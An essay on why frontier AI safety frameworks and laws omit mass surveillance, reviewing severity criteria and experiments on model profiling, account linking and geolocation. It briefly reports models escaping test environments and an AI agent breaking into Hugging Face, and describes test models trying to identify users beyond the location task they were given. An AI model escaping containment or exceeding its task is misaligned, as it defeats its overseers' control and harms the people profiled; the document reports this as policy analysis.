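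The letter mentions privacy violations once, in a quotation, and never mentions surveillance. It is mainly about fundamental rights in general, child sexual abuse material and intimate images shared without consent. CAIDP, a policy group that took part in the drafting, did name privacy among the risks that the third draft had downgraded.

Some of the criticism came from industry. In its comments, *EU AI Act*, Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models, repeats concerns about the selected risks that it had raised about the first draft. The letter's signatories feared that the chairs were "under huge pressure to minimise the Code to gain maximum sign up", but the letter gives no evidence for this motive. The chairs' stated reason was that other laws were a better fit.

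### How OpenAI uses this freedom

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the code's four mandatory risks and no others. OpenAI says it identifies risks through its own research and, where appropriate, with advice from academics, independent experts, industry bodies and governments. The framework doesn't mention human rights groups or list any risks that OpenAI considered and set aside. The document is only the public summary of OpenAI's EU framework, so the company may have told the AI Office more.

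OpenAI's document combines the EU and Californian definitions of risk. Its definition of systemic risk includes foreseeable and material risks of severe harm, such as a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage or losses. This leaves room for other kinds of severe harm, but the only figures are for deaths and money, and the EU definition requires neither. Someone who started from OpenAI's definition would be less likely to think of surveillance than someone who started from the EU AI Act.

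OpenAI's treatment of manipulation suggests that legal requirements affect which risks a developer's framework covers. The company removed persuasion from its voluntary framework in 2025, but its compliance framework includes manipulation, as the code requires. OpenAI estimates the severity and probability of the other three risks, but its approach to manipulation "remains exploratory" and has no defined tiers. It argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

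If the EU required developers to assess surveillance risks, OpenAI would probably add a short entry to its framework and promise further research. That would be a modest improvement, because the company would at least have to explain its approach to the AI Office.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office could not enforce these obligations until 2 August 2026. The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

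Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) reports that the EU sent information requests to more than 30 recipients, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The first request reportedly concerned systemic risk, after a summer in which several models had got out of their test environments and OpenAI's had broken into Hugging Face. When a journalist asked about the incidents with OpenAI's agents on 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier replied that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", according to Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*.

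The publicly known early enforcement has focused on loss of control, which is unsurprising a few months after a break-in at a well-known company. There is no sign yet of guidance on when providers should treat surveillance as a systemic risk. The AI Office could still raise the subject without amending the code, because signatories must consider its communications when they list possible risks.

Any person or organisation can also use a new complaints tool to report suspected violations within the AI Office's remit, according to Gao (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. A privacy group could complain that a signatory had never considered privacy when compiling its list of risks, but it would have trouble proving this because the relevant records are confidential.

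### The AI Act's bans apply to uses

The AI Act restricts some surveillance directly. Article 5 bans AI systems that build or expand facial recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping images from the internet or CCTV. It also bans, with some exceptions, systems that use biometric data such as faces to infer someone's race, political opinions or sexual orientation. Police may use live facial recognition in public places only for certain purposes, such as looking for a missing person.

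These bans work rather like a usage policy backed by fines. They apply to what people do with a system, or what they sell it for, however capable the underlying model is. A company that scrapes faces breaks the law whether it uses a crude matching program or the best model available. A developer doesn't break the law merely because its general-purpose model could work out where a stranger lives from a holiday photo, and the bans don't require the developer to find out whether the model can do this.

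They also leave out much of what a language model would be useful for. Someone who has a model read thousands of public posts and guess the writers' politics may not be using biometric data. The GDPR might still apply, but again to the person or organisation processing the data.

The Act's newer transparency rules similarly place the duty on the organisations that use a system. Since 2 August 2026, those using emotion recognition or biometric categorisation have had to tell the people affected. In Gao's example, a shop that uses cameras to read customers' expressions and show them targeted adverts has to put up a notice.

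A recent EU amendment to the Act gives the chairs' argument some support. From 2 December 2026, the Act will ban AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit content without the subject's consent. These were two of the main concerns in the March 2025 letter, and lawmakers addressed them outside the code. So a risk that the code leaves optional can still fall under a stricter rule elsewhere. Lawmakers have not adopted a comparable rule for general-purpose models that can identify or profile strangers.

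### Catastrophic risk in US state law

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing "catastrophic risk". This means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The model must also be doing at least one of the following:

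- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
- evading the control of its developer or user

New York's legislature originally passed the RAISE Act with a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Later amendments brought its wording close to California's and lowered the casualty threshold to 50. Illinois's SB 315 is broadly similar to both laws but goes further on checking compliance. Huxiu notes that SB 315 explicitly covers model development, and points to annual third-party audits as one way for states to oversee what happens before release.

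Mass surveillance would rarely meet California's definition. For example, an interior ministry might use a model to identify 10,000 anonymous critics of the government, then imprison them. Imprisonment alone is neither death nor serious injury. A court might value each person's lost freedom at $200,000, or $2 billion in total, but freedom and privacy are not property. If 60 of the prisoners died, the deaths might reach the casualty figure, provided they counted as a single incident.

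Even then, the model would not have done any of the three things on California's list. It would not have helped with a weapon, and it would have acted under the direction of officials and done what its user wanted. Lowering the threshold from 50 deaths to one would make no difference. This suggests that the small scale of its harms is not the only reason surveillance is missing. In California, at least, the law would exclude most surveillance at any scale because of the kind of conduct it covers.

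Two exceptions narrow SB 53 further. The first excludes lawful activity by the federal government, which could cover surveillance by a US agency acting within its powers. The second excludes risks from information that is publicly available elsewhere in substantially similar form. A developer could invoke the second exception for a single address or photograph, but less easily for a dossier that nobody had assembled before.

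Surveillance could qualify as part of another crime. If a model acting on its own stole private messages and blackmailed the people who wrote them for more than $1 billion, this could count as extortion. If it hacked a phone network and used the location data to help kill more than 50 people, the cyberattack could count. In both cases, only the money or the deaths would count toward the law's threshold, not the loss of privacy.

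Anthropic (2026) has proposed a similar approach for federal law. Its *Advanced AI Framework*, published in June, recommends a definition of catastrophic risk in line with California's and would require testing for biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated research. Anthropic chose these because it considers the potential harm severe, hard to reverse and plausible in the near term. Surveillance arguably meets the last two criteria, so the case for leaving it out depends largely on severity. The proposal would let the list change as understanding of AI improves. It would also leave states free to regulate risks outside the federal scheme, so a state could still require developers to test for surveillance.

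## The severity argument: harm to individuals and harm to society

Developers mostly justify their short lists of risk domains by severity. Anthropic made biological weapons a major initial focus because of the "potential consequences", while accepting that it could have prioritised numerous other security threats. Google DeepMind (2025) designed its framework to address risks "in proportion to their severity". Neither company applies this reasoning to surveillance, so readers have to judge whether it is severe enough using developers' general criteria. OpenAI and Anthropic have published theirs, and surveillance fits Anthropic's noticeably better.

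### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI tracks a capability only if it creates a risk that meets all of these criteria:

1. Plausible: there is an identifiable causal path from the capability to severe harm, and frontier AI enables it.
2. Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that "closely track the potential for the severe harm".
3. Severe: a plausible threat model would lead to severe harm.
4. Net new: nobody could bring about the outcome without frontier AI, using the tools of 2021 or so, "at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost".
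5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the severe harm immediately, or it is inevitable because there is no feasible way to remedy it.

OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. California's threshold is much lower, at 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. OpenAI set its threshold high so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size, and it says its other safety work covers many harms below that threshold.

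The same definition applies to OpenAI's Research Categories, so if surveillance can't cause or contribute to severe harm, OpenAI has a consistent reason for leaving it off both lists. The criteria date from April 2025 and are still in use. When OpenAI (2026) published its legal compliance framework in May, it called the older document "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

### What happened to persuasion

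OpenAI has never explained why it doesn't track surveillance, but it has explained why it stopped tracking persuasion, which is the closest precedent. The first version of its framework, published as a beta in December 2023, included persuasion as a tracked category alongside cybersecurity, CBRN weapons and model autonomy.

OpenAI was also able to test persuasion. In its August 2024 system card for GPT-4o, it rated the model "medium" for persuasion and "low" in the other three risk categories. Testers compared how far text written by the model and text written by people shifted readers' opinions on political topics. The model's text was no more persuasive overall, but it was more persuasive in three of twelve comparisons.

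Eight months later, OpenAI had removed persuasion from the framework. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced that the company would instead handle it through the Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave; limits on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying; and investigations of misuse, including covert influence operations. The framework itself also mentions OpenAI's work with C2PA, a group that develops standards for labelling where media comes from, and its support for state bills on the subject in Florida and California.

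OpenAI gave two reasons for the change. It believed that many of the challenges of AI persuasion needed solutions "at a systemic or societal level", and it said that persuasion did not fit the framework's definition of severe harm. These claims are different, because a company might think that AI propaganda could start a civil war and still think that labelling standards would do more about it than testing models would. OpenAI did not explain how it had concluded that persuasion was not severe enough. It might think that persuasion can't lead to thousands of deaths, or only that the path from a persuasive article to a death is too indirect to count.

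Either version could apply to surveillance. A government that profiles its critics also does its damage through politics, and most people would look to courts and legislatures for a remedy before a software company. But the societal solutions OpenAI had in mind for persuasion work partly because the target sees the message. A voter can check the label on a suspicious video, but a labelling standard does nothing for people whom a ministry profiles, because they never see the file.

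OpenAI still addressed persuasion after removing it from its framework, but the company gave up its commitment to measure each major new model's persuasiveness before release and to hold the model back if the result was bad enough.

### A million files

Suppose an interior ministry wants a file on each of one million residents, covering their politics, friends, health and habits. It already holds their public posts and various official records, but somebody has to read them. At 2.5 hours of reading per file, a figure based on an experiment, the job would take 2.5 million hours, or 1,250 analyst-years at about 2,000 hours a year. A small office with a good enough model could do the same work.

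This case meets OpenAI's plausibility criterion. As described, it fails the severity criterion because the files alone would not kill anyone. Whether it meets the other three criteria depends on how one reads their wording or describes the case.

There is a clear path from the files to harm. The model reads them and marks the government's critics, and the police visit those critics. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026), which describes what people have tried to do with its models, also includes surveillance as an area of misuse. Strictly, though, OpenAI requires a path to severe harm, so a sceptic about severity could reject the case here as well.

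Whether the risk is measurable depends on how strictly "closely" is read. A test on invented residents would track the ministry's ability to compile files quite well, but it would track the number of people hurt much less well, because that depends on the ministry. OpenAI's biology tests have a milder version of this problem. They cover tasks such as troubleshooting laboratory work, and OpenAI describes its automated tests as measuring "proxies" for a threshold. It is hard to see why a proxy would be good enough for a weapon that nobody has built yet but not for compiling files.

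Severity depends almost entirely on what happens after the model has finished:

| What the ministry does with the files | Result | Severe harm under OpenAI's definition? |
|---|---|---|
| Stores them and never acts on them | One million people profiled | No |
| Has 1% of the residents dismissed, at a cost of $50,000 each | $500 million in lost income | No |
| Imprisons 2% of the residents | 20,000 prisoners | Only if imprisonment is a grave injury |
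| Kills or gravely injures 0.3% of the residents | 3,000 victims | Yes |

The model does the same work in all four rows. Counting the loss of privacy itself as economic damage wouldn't bring the total to $200 billion either. Each resident's loss would have to be worth $200,000, and even at the $5,000 that Illinois's biometric privacy law allows for a reckless violation, the total would be only $5 billion.

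How the outcome is described matters most for the "net new" criterion. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time staff in 1989, so a determined state could certainly find 1,250 analysts. A ministry having files on a million residents is therefore not new, but having them for the price of a small office probably is, and OpenAI's wording expressly allows for cost. It also allows for new kinds of actor. OpenAI tracks help for novices who want to make known biological weapons, although states made such weapons decades ago. By the same logic, it would be new if a town's police force or a medium-sized employer could do what once took an agency like the Stasi.

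Surveillance on a larger scale is new under any interpretation. If the government of a country of 50 million people wanted to reread everyone's material each month, it would need 1.5 billion hours of work a year, or 750,000 analysts, more than eight times the Stasi's full-time staff.

Whether the harm meets the fifth criterion depends on who governs. In a country with working courts, a judge can order the ministry to delete the files and compensate the residents, and voters can remove the minister. Some damage would remain, since nobody can make an official forget who is gay or who leaked a document, but it would be odd to call the harm as a whole irremediable. If the ministry controls the courts and has used the files to arrest the opposition, there may be nobody left who can order a remedy. The harm probably isn't instantaneous in either country, because the residents don't know about the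 files.

So OpenAI can leave surveillance out without breaking its own rules. But it doesn't always require a capability to cause deaths directly. It tracks AI self-improvement, although giving a researcher an AI assistant doesn't itself kill anyone, because new capabilities and risks might emerge faster than anyone could oversee them. Similarly, part of its concern about cyberattacks is that automation might upset the balance between attackers and defenders. Both arguments are about changes that make later disasters more likely. One could argue the same way about a shift in the balance between a government and its citizens, and OpenAI would need a further reason to reject that argument.

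### Anthropic's criteria

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, sets out in an appendix how the company chooses its threat models. It says that it would rather give extra attention to a small number of risks than spread itself thin over many, and that safeguards developed for a few risks often turn out to be useful for others. It considers:

- whether the potential damage is high and also likely
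- whether AI clearly adds risk beyond other technologies and background conditions
- whether the scenario survives a comparison with history, so that attacks which have been rare or less damaging get lower priority unless there is a specific reason to expect AI to change the pattern
- other factors, such as whether work on the threat would help with other priority threats, and how hard it would be to get early warning and respond in time

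Anthropic does not set a fixed number of deaths as a threshold. It sometimes makes rough estimates of expected damage, multiplying the size of each potential harm by its probability, and otherwise reasons informally. By that calculation, a one-in-10,000 chance of ten million deaths would count the same as the certainty of a thousand. This strengthens the case for including surveillance a little, because the harm is very likely and some governments already carry it out. But Anthropic gives no method for weighing 20,000 wrongful imprisonments, or a population that is afraid to speak, against deaths in a pandemic.

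History gives more reason to worry about surveillance than about biological terrorism. Successful attacks with biological weapons have been rare, and the anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people. Many states have had secret police forces, some of which helped to kill or imprison enormous numbers of people. Anthropic can reply that AI may change the pattern for biology, which is the exception it allows for. Even so, it is a little strange that surveillance, which has the longer record of harm, needs a special argument to be listed.

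Surveillance does worse on the need for a clear role for AI, since governments spied on people without it. It probably also does worse on the last point, because stopping a model from compiling files on people wouldn't obviously help Anthropic stop it from sabotaging research. On the other hand, early warning is difficult when people don't know they are being spied on.

The strongest argument against including surveillance is the meaning of catastrophic risk. Anthropic uses the term for the most severe potential harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". A million surveillance files in one country would not normally qualify, but a surveillance technique that made autocracies everywhere much harder to remove might.

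Anthropic already accepts something close to this. The scaling policy mentions only the "global balance of power", but the Risk Report says that automated research under human control could disrupt the balance of power "both within and between nations". So the company does worry about a dangerous shift of power inside a country, but it tracks only one possible cause, rapid technical progress.

The appendix also gives examples of risks that other teams at Anthropic work on, including child safety, political bias, self-harm, job losses, cyberattacks and sycophancy. Surveillance isn't among them, although these are only examples.

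Anthropic's next Risk Report, published in August 2026, covered essentially the same threats. The company had renamed the sabotage threat "misalignment in high-stakes settings" and raised its rating from "very low" to "low". In May, it had also revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons (Anthropic, 2026). *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a review on the security blog rud.is, and the LessWrong post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* mention no change to the criteria for choosing threats. A comment under the LessWrong post notes that the chapter on automated research again covers power shifts within or between nations but not disruption to the labour market.

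Like the scaling policy, both risk reports leave out cyberattacks as a separate threat. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI as thezvi, finds this odd. He takes the argument to be that cyberattacks are not catastrophic enough on their own, but thinks Anthropic has to deal with them in practice. It largely does. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* calls offensive cyber the biggest driver of change in the document, with effects on monitoring, data retention and security. Anthropic also kept its Mythos 5 model from general release because tests had shown a large increase in hacking ability.

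A risk can therefore miss the severity bar and still delay a release, provided that the developer tests for it.

### The case that privacy harm is individual and recoverable

No developer has published a severity argument specifically about surveillance, but a fair version would start from the point that privacy harm happens to one person at a time. An employer finds out about an illness, or a man finds his former wife's new address. The second case can end in murder, which is as severe as harm to one person can be, but it doesn't spread to others as an infection does in a pandemic. Much of the harm is also recoverable, at least in principle, since people can move house, sue, change their phone number or find another job. Society survives, and it can learn from the first cases and pass a law before there are many more.

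Frameworks also take substantial resources, so it makes sense to reserve them for irreversible harms and deal with the rest through account bans and the courts. This is a good argument for leaving out stalkers and most employers who pry into their workers' lives, and it would justify leaving out many of the harms described in the privacy literature.

The severity argument works less well for surveillance by a government ministry than for stalking. All harm falls on individuals in the end, including the harm from a pandemic. OpenAI's definition of severe harm adds up individual injuries and losses, so a cyberattack can qualify even if each victim loses only a few hundred dollars. A risk probably belongs in a framework if a single actor or event can harm very many people together. A ministry with files on a million people can do this, unlike a stalker with one person's address.

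Surveillance also affects people who have no file, because those who expect to be watched may censor themselves. Jonathon Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016) compared traffic to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related topics before and after June 2013, when Edward Snowden's disclosures about the US National Security Agency made the news. Views fell suddenly, although reading an encyclopedia is legal. A fall in page views is a much smaller harm than the loss of democracy, and the study covers only one country and one kind of reading. Still, deleting a file or compensating its subject would not repair this harm.

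### How surveillance could keep rulers in power

The strongest reason to consider surveillance catastrophic is that it might help a government stay in power indefinitely. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, Forethought, 2025) develops the more general argument. People who seize power have always needed soldiers to hold the streets and officials to keep the state running, and those soldiers and officials can refuse. In August 1991, for example, a Soviet coup collapsed within three days after commandos declined to storm the Russian parliament. If AI systems can do the work of soldiers and officials, and are loyal to whoever controls them, this protection disappears.

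Davidson and colleagues are more concerned with AI that replaces a ruler's helpers than with AI that watches his opponents, but their argument also applies to surveillance. Mass surveillance used to require many workers, which made it expensive but also gave those workers chances to resist it. In a programme with 1,250 analysts, every analyst knows about it, and some will find relatives in the files. One might go to a journalist, and others might quietly leave information out. A model that reads everything for a dozen loyal officials removes most of these chances to resist, along with the cost of the analysts' wages.

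People who dislike a government will usually take to the streets only if they expect others to join them, so somebody has to organise, and organising leaves traces. A government that can identify the organisers while there are still only twenty of them may never need to shoot at a crowd. Its repression would then cause very few deaths but work better than repression that kills thousands. A severity test based on casualties would rate the more effective repression as less severe, which seems like a flaw in the test.

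In his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, treats surveillance as one of the main tools, along with autonomous weapons, propaganda and strategic planning, that a state or company could use to seize or keep power with AI. He expects that a powerful enough system could list everyone who disagrees with a government, including people who have never said so openly. He also thinks that today's autocracies are limited in how repressive they can be because they need people to carry out orders, and that AI could remove this limit.

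Amodei sees this danger in democracies as well as autocracies. One of his examples is the US government recording conversations in public places, which he thinks might well be constitutional. Until recently, such recordings would have been of little use because nobody could have listened to them all, but AI could transcribe them and work out the loyalties of much of the population. He regards domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda as lines democracies should not cross.

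This makes it hard to argue that the gap in Anthropic's framework exists because the company's leaders consider surveillance a minor risk. But it doesn't show that Anthropic is inconsistent, since one can believe that AI surveillance is among the worst things that could happen and still think that testing Claude for it before release would achieve little. Amodei was also writing under his own name, largely about systems more powerful than those on sale at the time, and he proposed remedies that a scaling policy can't provide, such as export controls on chips, new laws and an international taboo.

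Both works rely on history and forecasts of AI capabilities rather than measurements, and neither provides a way to estimate how much longer a given government would survive with a better AI model. Much of the case for tracking AI self-improvement has the same limitations, but developers track it anyway.

### Whether a model can do this without institutions

The main objection is that a model can't keep anyone in power by itself. That also takes a state that has already collected the data, police who will act on the results, prisons to put people in and courts that won't interfere. A country with all of these is in serious trouble with or without a language model, and without them the model's output has little effect.

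Good evidence for this comes from Xinjiang, where the Chinese government interned very large numbers of Uyghurs and other Muslims. In 2019 the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published leaked official documents, including a bulletin about one week in June 2017. That week, a police data platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious. Officials sent 15,683 of them to internment camps and detained another 706 on criminal grounds.

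This shows that surveillance can contribute to severe harm at scale. A database produced a list of names, and within days almost two-thirds of the people on it were in a camp. But the authorities did this without a frontier model, years before ChatGPT, and they needed checkpoints, compulsory data collection, a huge police force and the camps themselves. The example is therefore strong evidence that surveillance meets OpenAI's third criterion, but it makes it harder to argue that surveillance meets the fourth.

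*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), by Rohin Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind, divides the risks of advanced AI into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. Structural risks include harms that depend on institutions. They arise from the interaction of many people, organisations or AI systems, where changing one person's behaviour or one system's safeguards would not have prevented the harm. The paper leaves them out of its scope because each tends to need its own solution, and many call for new norms or institutions that an AI developer can't create alone.

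This is a respectable reason for leaving a risk to others, and it resembles what OpenAI said about persuasion. Some surveillance fits the description well. If every large employer starts using AI to read its workers' messages because its competitors do, no single company has caused the loss of privacy, and if one model refused, employers would just switch to another.

The ministry example fits the structural category much less well. The ministry asks a model for a list of the government's critics so that the police can arrest them. This is misuse under the paper's own definitions, because a user deliberately instructs the system to cause harm against the developer's wishes. Misuse is one of the two risks the paper sets out to address. The ministry also needs police and prisons to carry out the harm, but a terrorist likewise needs a laboratory and a way to release the pathogen, and developers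 don't classify biological terrorism as structural.

The institutional objection is also weaker than it looks because most governments already have police, prisons and large databases, but many lack enough people to read everything. The need for institutions is a good reason to expect little political harm from a private user with no power over anyone, but it doesn't justify dismissing the risk from governments that already have those institutions.

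## Experiments that measure surveillance capability

Surveillance might be missing from safety frameworks because it is hard to measure, though no developer has said so. A framework can't set a threshold for an ability that nobody knows how to test. OpenAI tracks only risks that it can measure, and the drafters of the EU code once used a similar criterion. Since 2023, researchers have tested whether models can do parts of an investigator's job, and Anthropic published its own tests in September 2026. These experiments measure fairly well what a model can find out about people, but they are much less useful for estimating how much damage someone would do with that information.

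### Guessing personal details

In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) gave nine language models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked them to infer eight personal details, including age, income, location and relationship status. In their example, a commenter complains about waiting to make a "hook turn" on the way to work, and GPT-4 infers that the commenter lives in Melbourne, where drivers often make this manoeuvre.

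GPT-4 did best overall. Its first guess was right about 85% of the time, and one of its top three guesses was right 95% of the time. The researchers estimated that it did the work at a hundredth of the cost of human labellers and 240 times as fast. With explicit mentions of places, names and dates stripped from the comments, GPT-4 could still work out 55% of locations, down from 86%.

An answer counted as correct if it matched the label the researchers had assigned by hand after reading the same profile. They didn't check these labels with the Reddit users, so a model couldn't score better than the labellers, and any mistake it shared with them counted as a success. The researchers also dropped about 10% of their labels because they weren't sure of them, which probably removed some of the hardest cases. The accuracy figures are therefore somewhat uncertain, but the difference in cost is so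 large that this hardly matters to the argument about labour.

Before publishing their paper in October 2023, Staab and colleagues gave OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google access to their data. They also released 525 invented examples that anyone could use for similar tests. A crude test of profiling ability was therefore available when OpenAI published the first version of its framework two months later.

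### Linking accounts

Deanonymizing a pseudonymous user requires both profiling them and connecting the profile to a person. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) includes a test of how well models can link accounts. The company had a model write WhatsApp, Telegram, Instagram and Facebook content for two fictional protest movements, one in Mexico City and one in Kolkata. The resulting 200 tasks (68 easy, 68 medium and 64 hard) differed in the number of accounts and how much evidence connected them.

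In each task, the model had to work out which accounts belonged to the same person and classify each person as a target of interest, a target's close associate, or irrelevant to the investigation. A government that wanted to arrest the organisers of a protest would need to do much the same work.

Anthropic scored both parts by F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of a model's answers that are correct, and recall is the share of the correct answers that it finds. F1 is their harmonic mean:

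F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose there are 16 true links between accounts, and a model proposes 10, of which 8 are correct. Its precision is 80%, its recall is 50% and its F1 is about 0.62. A model that linked every account to every other would have perfect recall but very low precision, and so a very low F1.

Claude Mythos Preview did best on both parts. Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, linked accounts about as well as the leading models on easy and medium tasks, but fell behind on hard ones, where the fictional people took more care to hide. It was comparable to Mythos 5 and Opus 5, two of Anthropic's most capable models, at classifying people. Because Kimi K3's weights are public, anyone can already download a model with much of this capability.

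A typical task contained about 37,000 words, which a human analyst would need about 2.5 hours just to read. The earlier example of a ministry with a million files uses this figure of 2.5 hours. Mythos Preview took about 11 minutes to produce its complete assessment. Anthropic warns that the invented posts are repetitive and sound unnatural, and it treats the results as a comparison between models rather than an estimate of how well the models would do on real people.

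Experiments on real people have a different problem, which is that researchers can't check whether they have identified an anonymous person unless they already know who it is, and then the person isn't anonymous. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, mostly got around this by removing the links between accounts that people had openly connected, or by splitting one person's posts in two and testing whether a model could match the halves. Co-author Nicholas Carlini works at Anthropic.

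One experiment tested an AI agent with web search on the edited profiles of 338 people who post on Hacker News, a technology forum. The agent correctly identified 226 of them, or 67%. When it gave a name, it was right 90% of the time. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4, which is consistent with the earlier figure of $20,000 for unmasking 10,000 accounts.

A larger experiment tested whether 987 LinkedIn profiles could be matched to the same people's accounts among about 89,000 on Hacker News. It compared a system built on language models with an older statistical method that had been used to identify people from their film ratings. At 99% precision, the language model system found 45% of the matches and the older method found 0.1%. This is unusually direct evidence that language models add capability beyond earlier tools, although the older method was designed for structured databases and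 had to be adapted.

The system found far fewer matches when people had revealed less. Among Reddit users who discussed films in different communities, it found only 2.8% of matches at 99% precision. At 90% precision, it found 3% of the people who had mentioned one film in both places, but 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more. Someone who posts rarely and keeps to one subject still has some protection.

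Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that people who publicly link their accounts are probably easier to find than people who are trying to hide. They also tried their agent on 33 scientists whose partly redacted interviews Anthropic had released. It proposed names for 11, and the researchers judged nine correct. This test is more realistic, but the score is uncertain because the researchers had to verify the matches themselves.

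The precision figures also depend on how many of the people being sought are in the database. Suppose a ministry compares 10,000 anonymous accounts with a database of known people, using a model that finds half of the true matches and gives a wrong name for 100 accounts. If the owners of all 10,000 accounts are in the database, the model gets 5,000 names right and 100 wrong, a precision of 98%. If only 100 of the owners are in the database, it gets 50 right and 100 wrong, so two-thirds of the people it names are misidentified.

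In most of the published tests, every account had a match, as in the first case. An attacker in the second case could limit itself to the most confident matches. The researchers estimated that a system doing this could find about 9% of the matches with 90% precision, even if only one account in 10,000 had a match. A developer testing for mass surveillance would need to report results for when matches are rare as well as when they are common.

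### Locating people

Location guesses are easier to score, because their distance from the true location can be measured. Anthropic tested models on 6,000 geotagged Flickr photos, with the tags hidden and no access to search or other tools. It also gave them a restricted search tool and a week of tweets from each of 1,697 people in a public dataset collected in 2010. The models had to find each person's home, which Anthropic defined as the centre of the small area where the person tweeted most.

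| Model | Photos: median error | Photos: within 1 km | Tweets: median error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 37.0 km | 23.7% | 20.1 km |
| Mythos 5 | 47.2 km | 23.1% | 20.9 km |
| Opus 5 | 181 km | 18.0% | 21.7 km |
| Sonnet 5 | 384 km | 9.9% | 31.3 km |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 385 km | 16.7% | 26.4 km |

To compare the models with humans on photos, Anthropic used results from 458 matches of GeoGuessr, a game in which players guess where a Street View scene is. The median error was 151 km for players in the top division and 1,714 km for those in the Gold Division. Anthropic concludes that the best models are approaching superhuman ability on outdoor photos. That is plausible, but the models and the players saw different images. Players could move around in the scene, which gave them an advantage, while the models' Flickr photos were more varied and not confined to streets.

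The models might also have seen the photos during training, since they were public. Anthropic checked for this with photos taken after the models' training data ended, and got a similar distribution of results. For the tweets, it gave the models only the dataset's pseudonyms for 185 people and asked where they lived. A model that had memorised the dataset could have answered, but none was more accurate than always guessing New York City. A monitor also blocked any search that included a pseudonym or copied a user's post word for word.

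A median error of 20 km is usually enough to identify someone's metropolitan area, but not their home. For 135 of the 1,697 people, or 8%, at least one of six models consistently guessed a location within 1 km of home. Of these, 95 had revealed where they lived by mentioning things like a university hall, a street or a postcode. Anthropic attributed another 23 mostly to luck. The models located the remaining 17, about 1% of the sample, from subtler clues such as slang, bus lines and local sports teams.

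The ability can still do harm, although the 1% figure makes it look less uncanny. Anyone could have spotted a street name in one person's tweets, but finding the people who mention one among 1,697 users used to mean reading all of their tweets.

Anthropic's precautions may also have lowered the scores. The models often tried to work out who the users were, though Anthropic had asked only for their location. After one user posted a tribute to a grandmother, both Mythos models looked up her surname in genealogy or similar records, but their guesses were still about 90 km from the user's home. The company thinks models would do better with unrestricted search and permission to identify people, but it is wary of testing this. Ethical concerns are therefore part of why surveillance capability is hard to measure, as they are for weapons.

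### Investigating volunteers

Researchers can avoid most of these compromises by asking people for permission. In *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling*, Paleka, Lermen and colleagues (2026) built an agent that writes a dossier on a named person from sources anyone can query online, then asked the subjects how accurate their dossiers were. Paleka is affiliated with METR, which first proposed frontier safety frameworks.

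*Интернет помнит всё, а ИИ знает, где искать* (2026), an account of the paper by the Russian security news site SecurityLab, reports that about 140 people volunteered and 89 read their dossiers in full. The average dossier ran to 12,800 words and cost about $100 to produce. Volunteers rated accuracy at 8.2 out of 10 on average and thought a person would typically have needed about 30 hours to do the same work. One learned that the agent had uncovered an affair, and another that it had worked out a home address he believed was nowhere online.

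The researchers also hired three private investigators at an average of $72 an hour and asked them 88 questions about seven of the volunteers. The investigators could use their usual databases and AI tools. After about four hours on each volunteer, they had answered 55% of the questions correctly, at an average cost of $284 per person. The agent matched their accuracy for $16 per person and reached 78% when it could spend $70. At $16 each, investigating 10,000 people would cost $160,000, compared with $2.84 million for the investigators.

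Seven people is a very small sample, and the rules prevented the investigators from interviewing witnesses or visiting places. The volunteers may also differ from people who have reason to hide. One volunteer tried planting false details about himself, according to ifanr's *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026), a Chinese report on the study. The most effective, an invented girlfriend, raised the agent's costs by 5%. This was only one person's attempt, but the method would be easy to repeat with more people and better disguises.

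### What a threshold would still need

A developer could run any of these tests before releasing a model, but it would still have to solve problems of varying difficulty to turn the results into a capability threshold.

Realistic data is probably the easiest, because developers can afford to recruit more volunteers. At $100 a dossier, investigating 1,000 people would cost $100,000, plus the cost of recruiting them and checking the results. Finding a suitable mix of people would be harder. *Profiling for Pennies* (2026), another profiling experiment, used 30 consenting computer scientists, whose publications and professional pages made them unusually easy to research. This is a sensible way to find the upper limit of a model's ability, but a poor guide to how well it would profile people with less information online.

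The same experiment showed that refusals can hide a model's capabilities. Without web search, Qwen3 Coder refused 97% of the requests and DeepSeek V3 refused none. A developer can deal with this by testing a version of its model that doesn't refuse, as frameworks already encourage for other risks.

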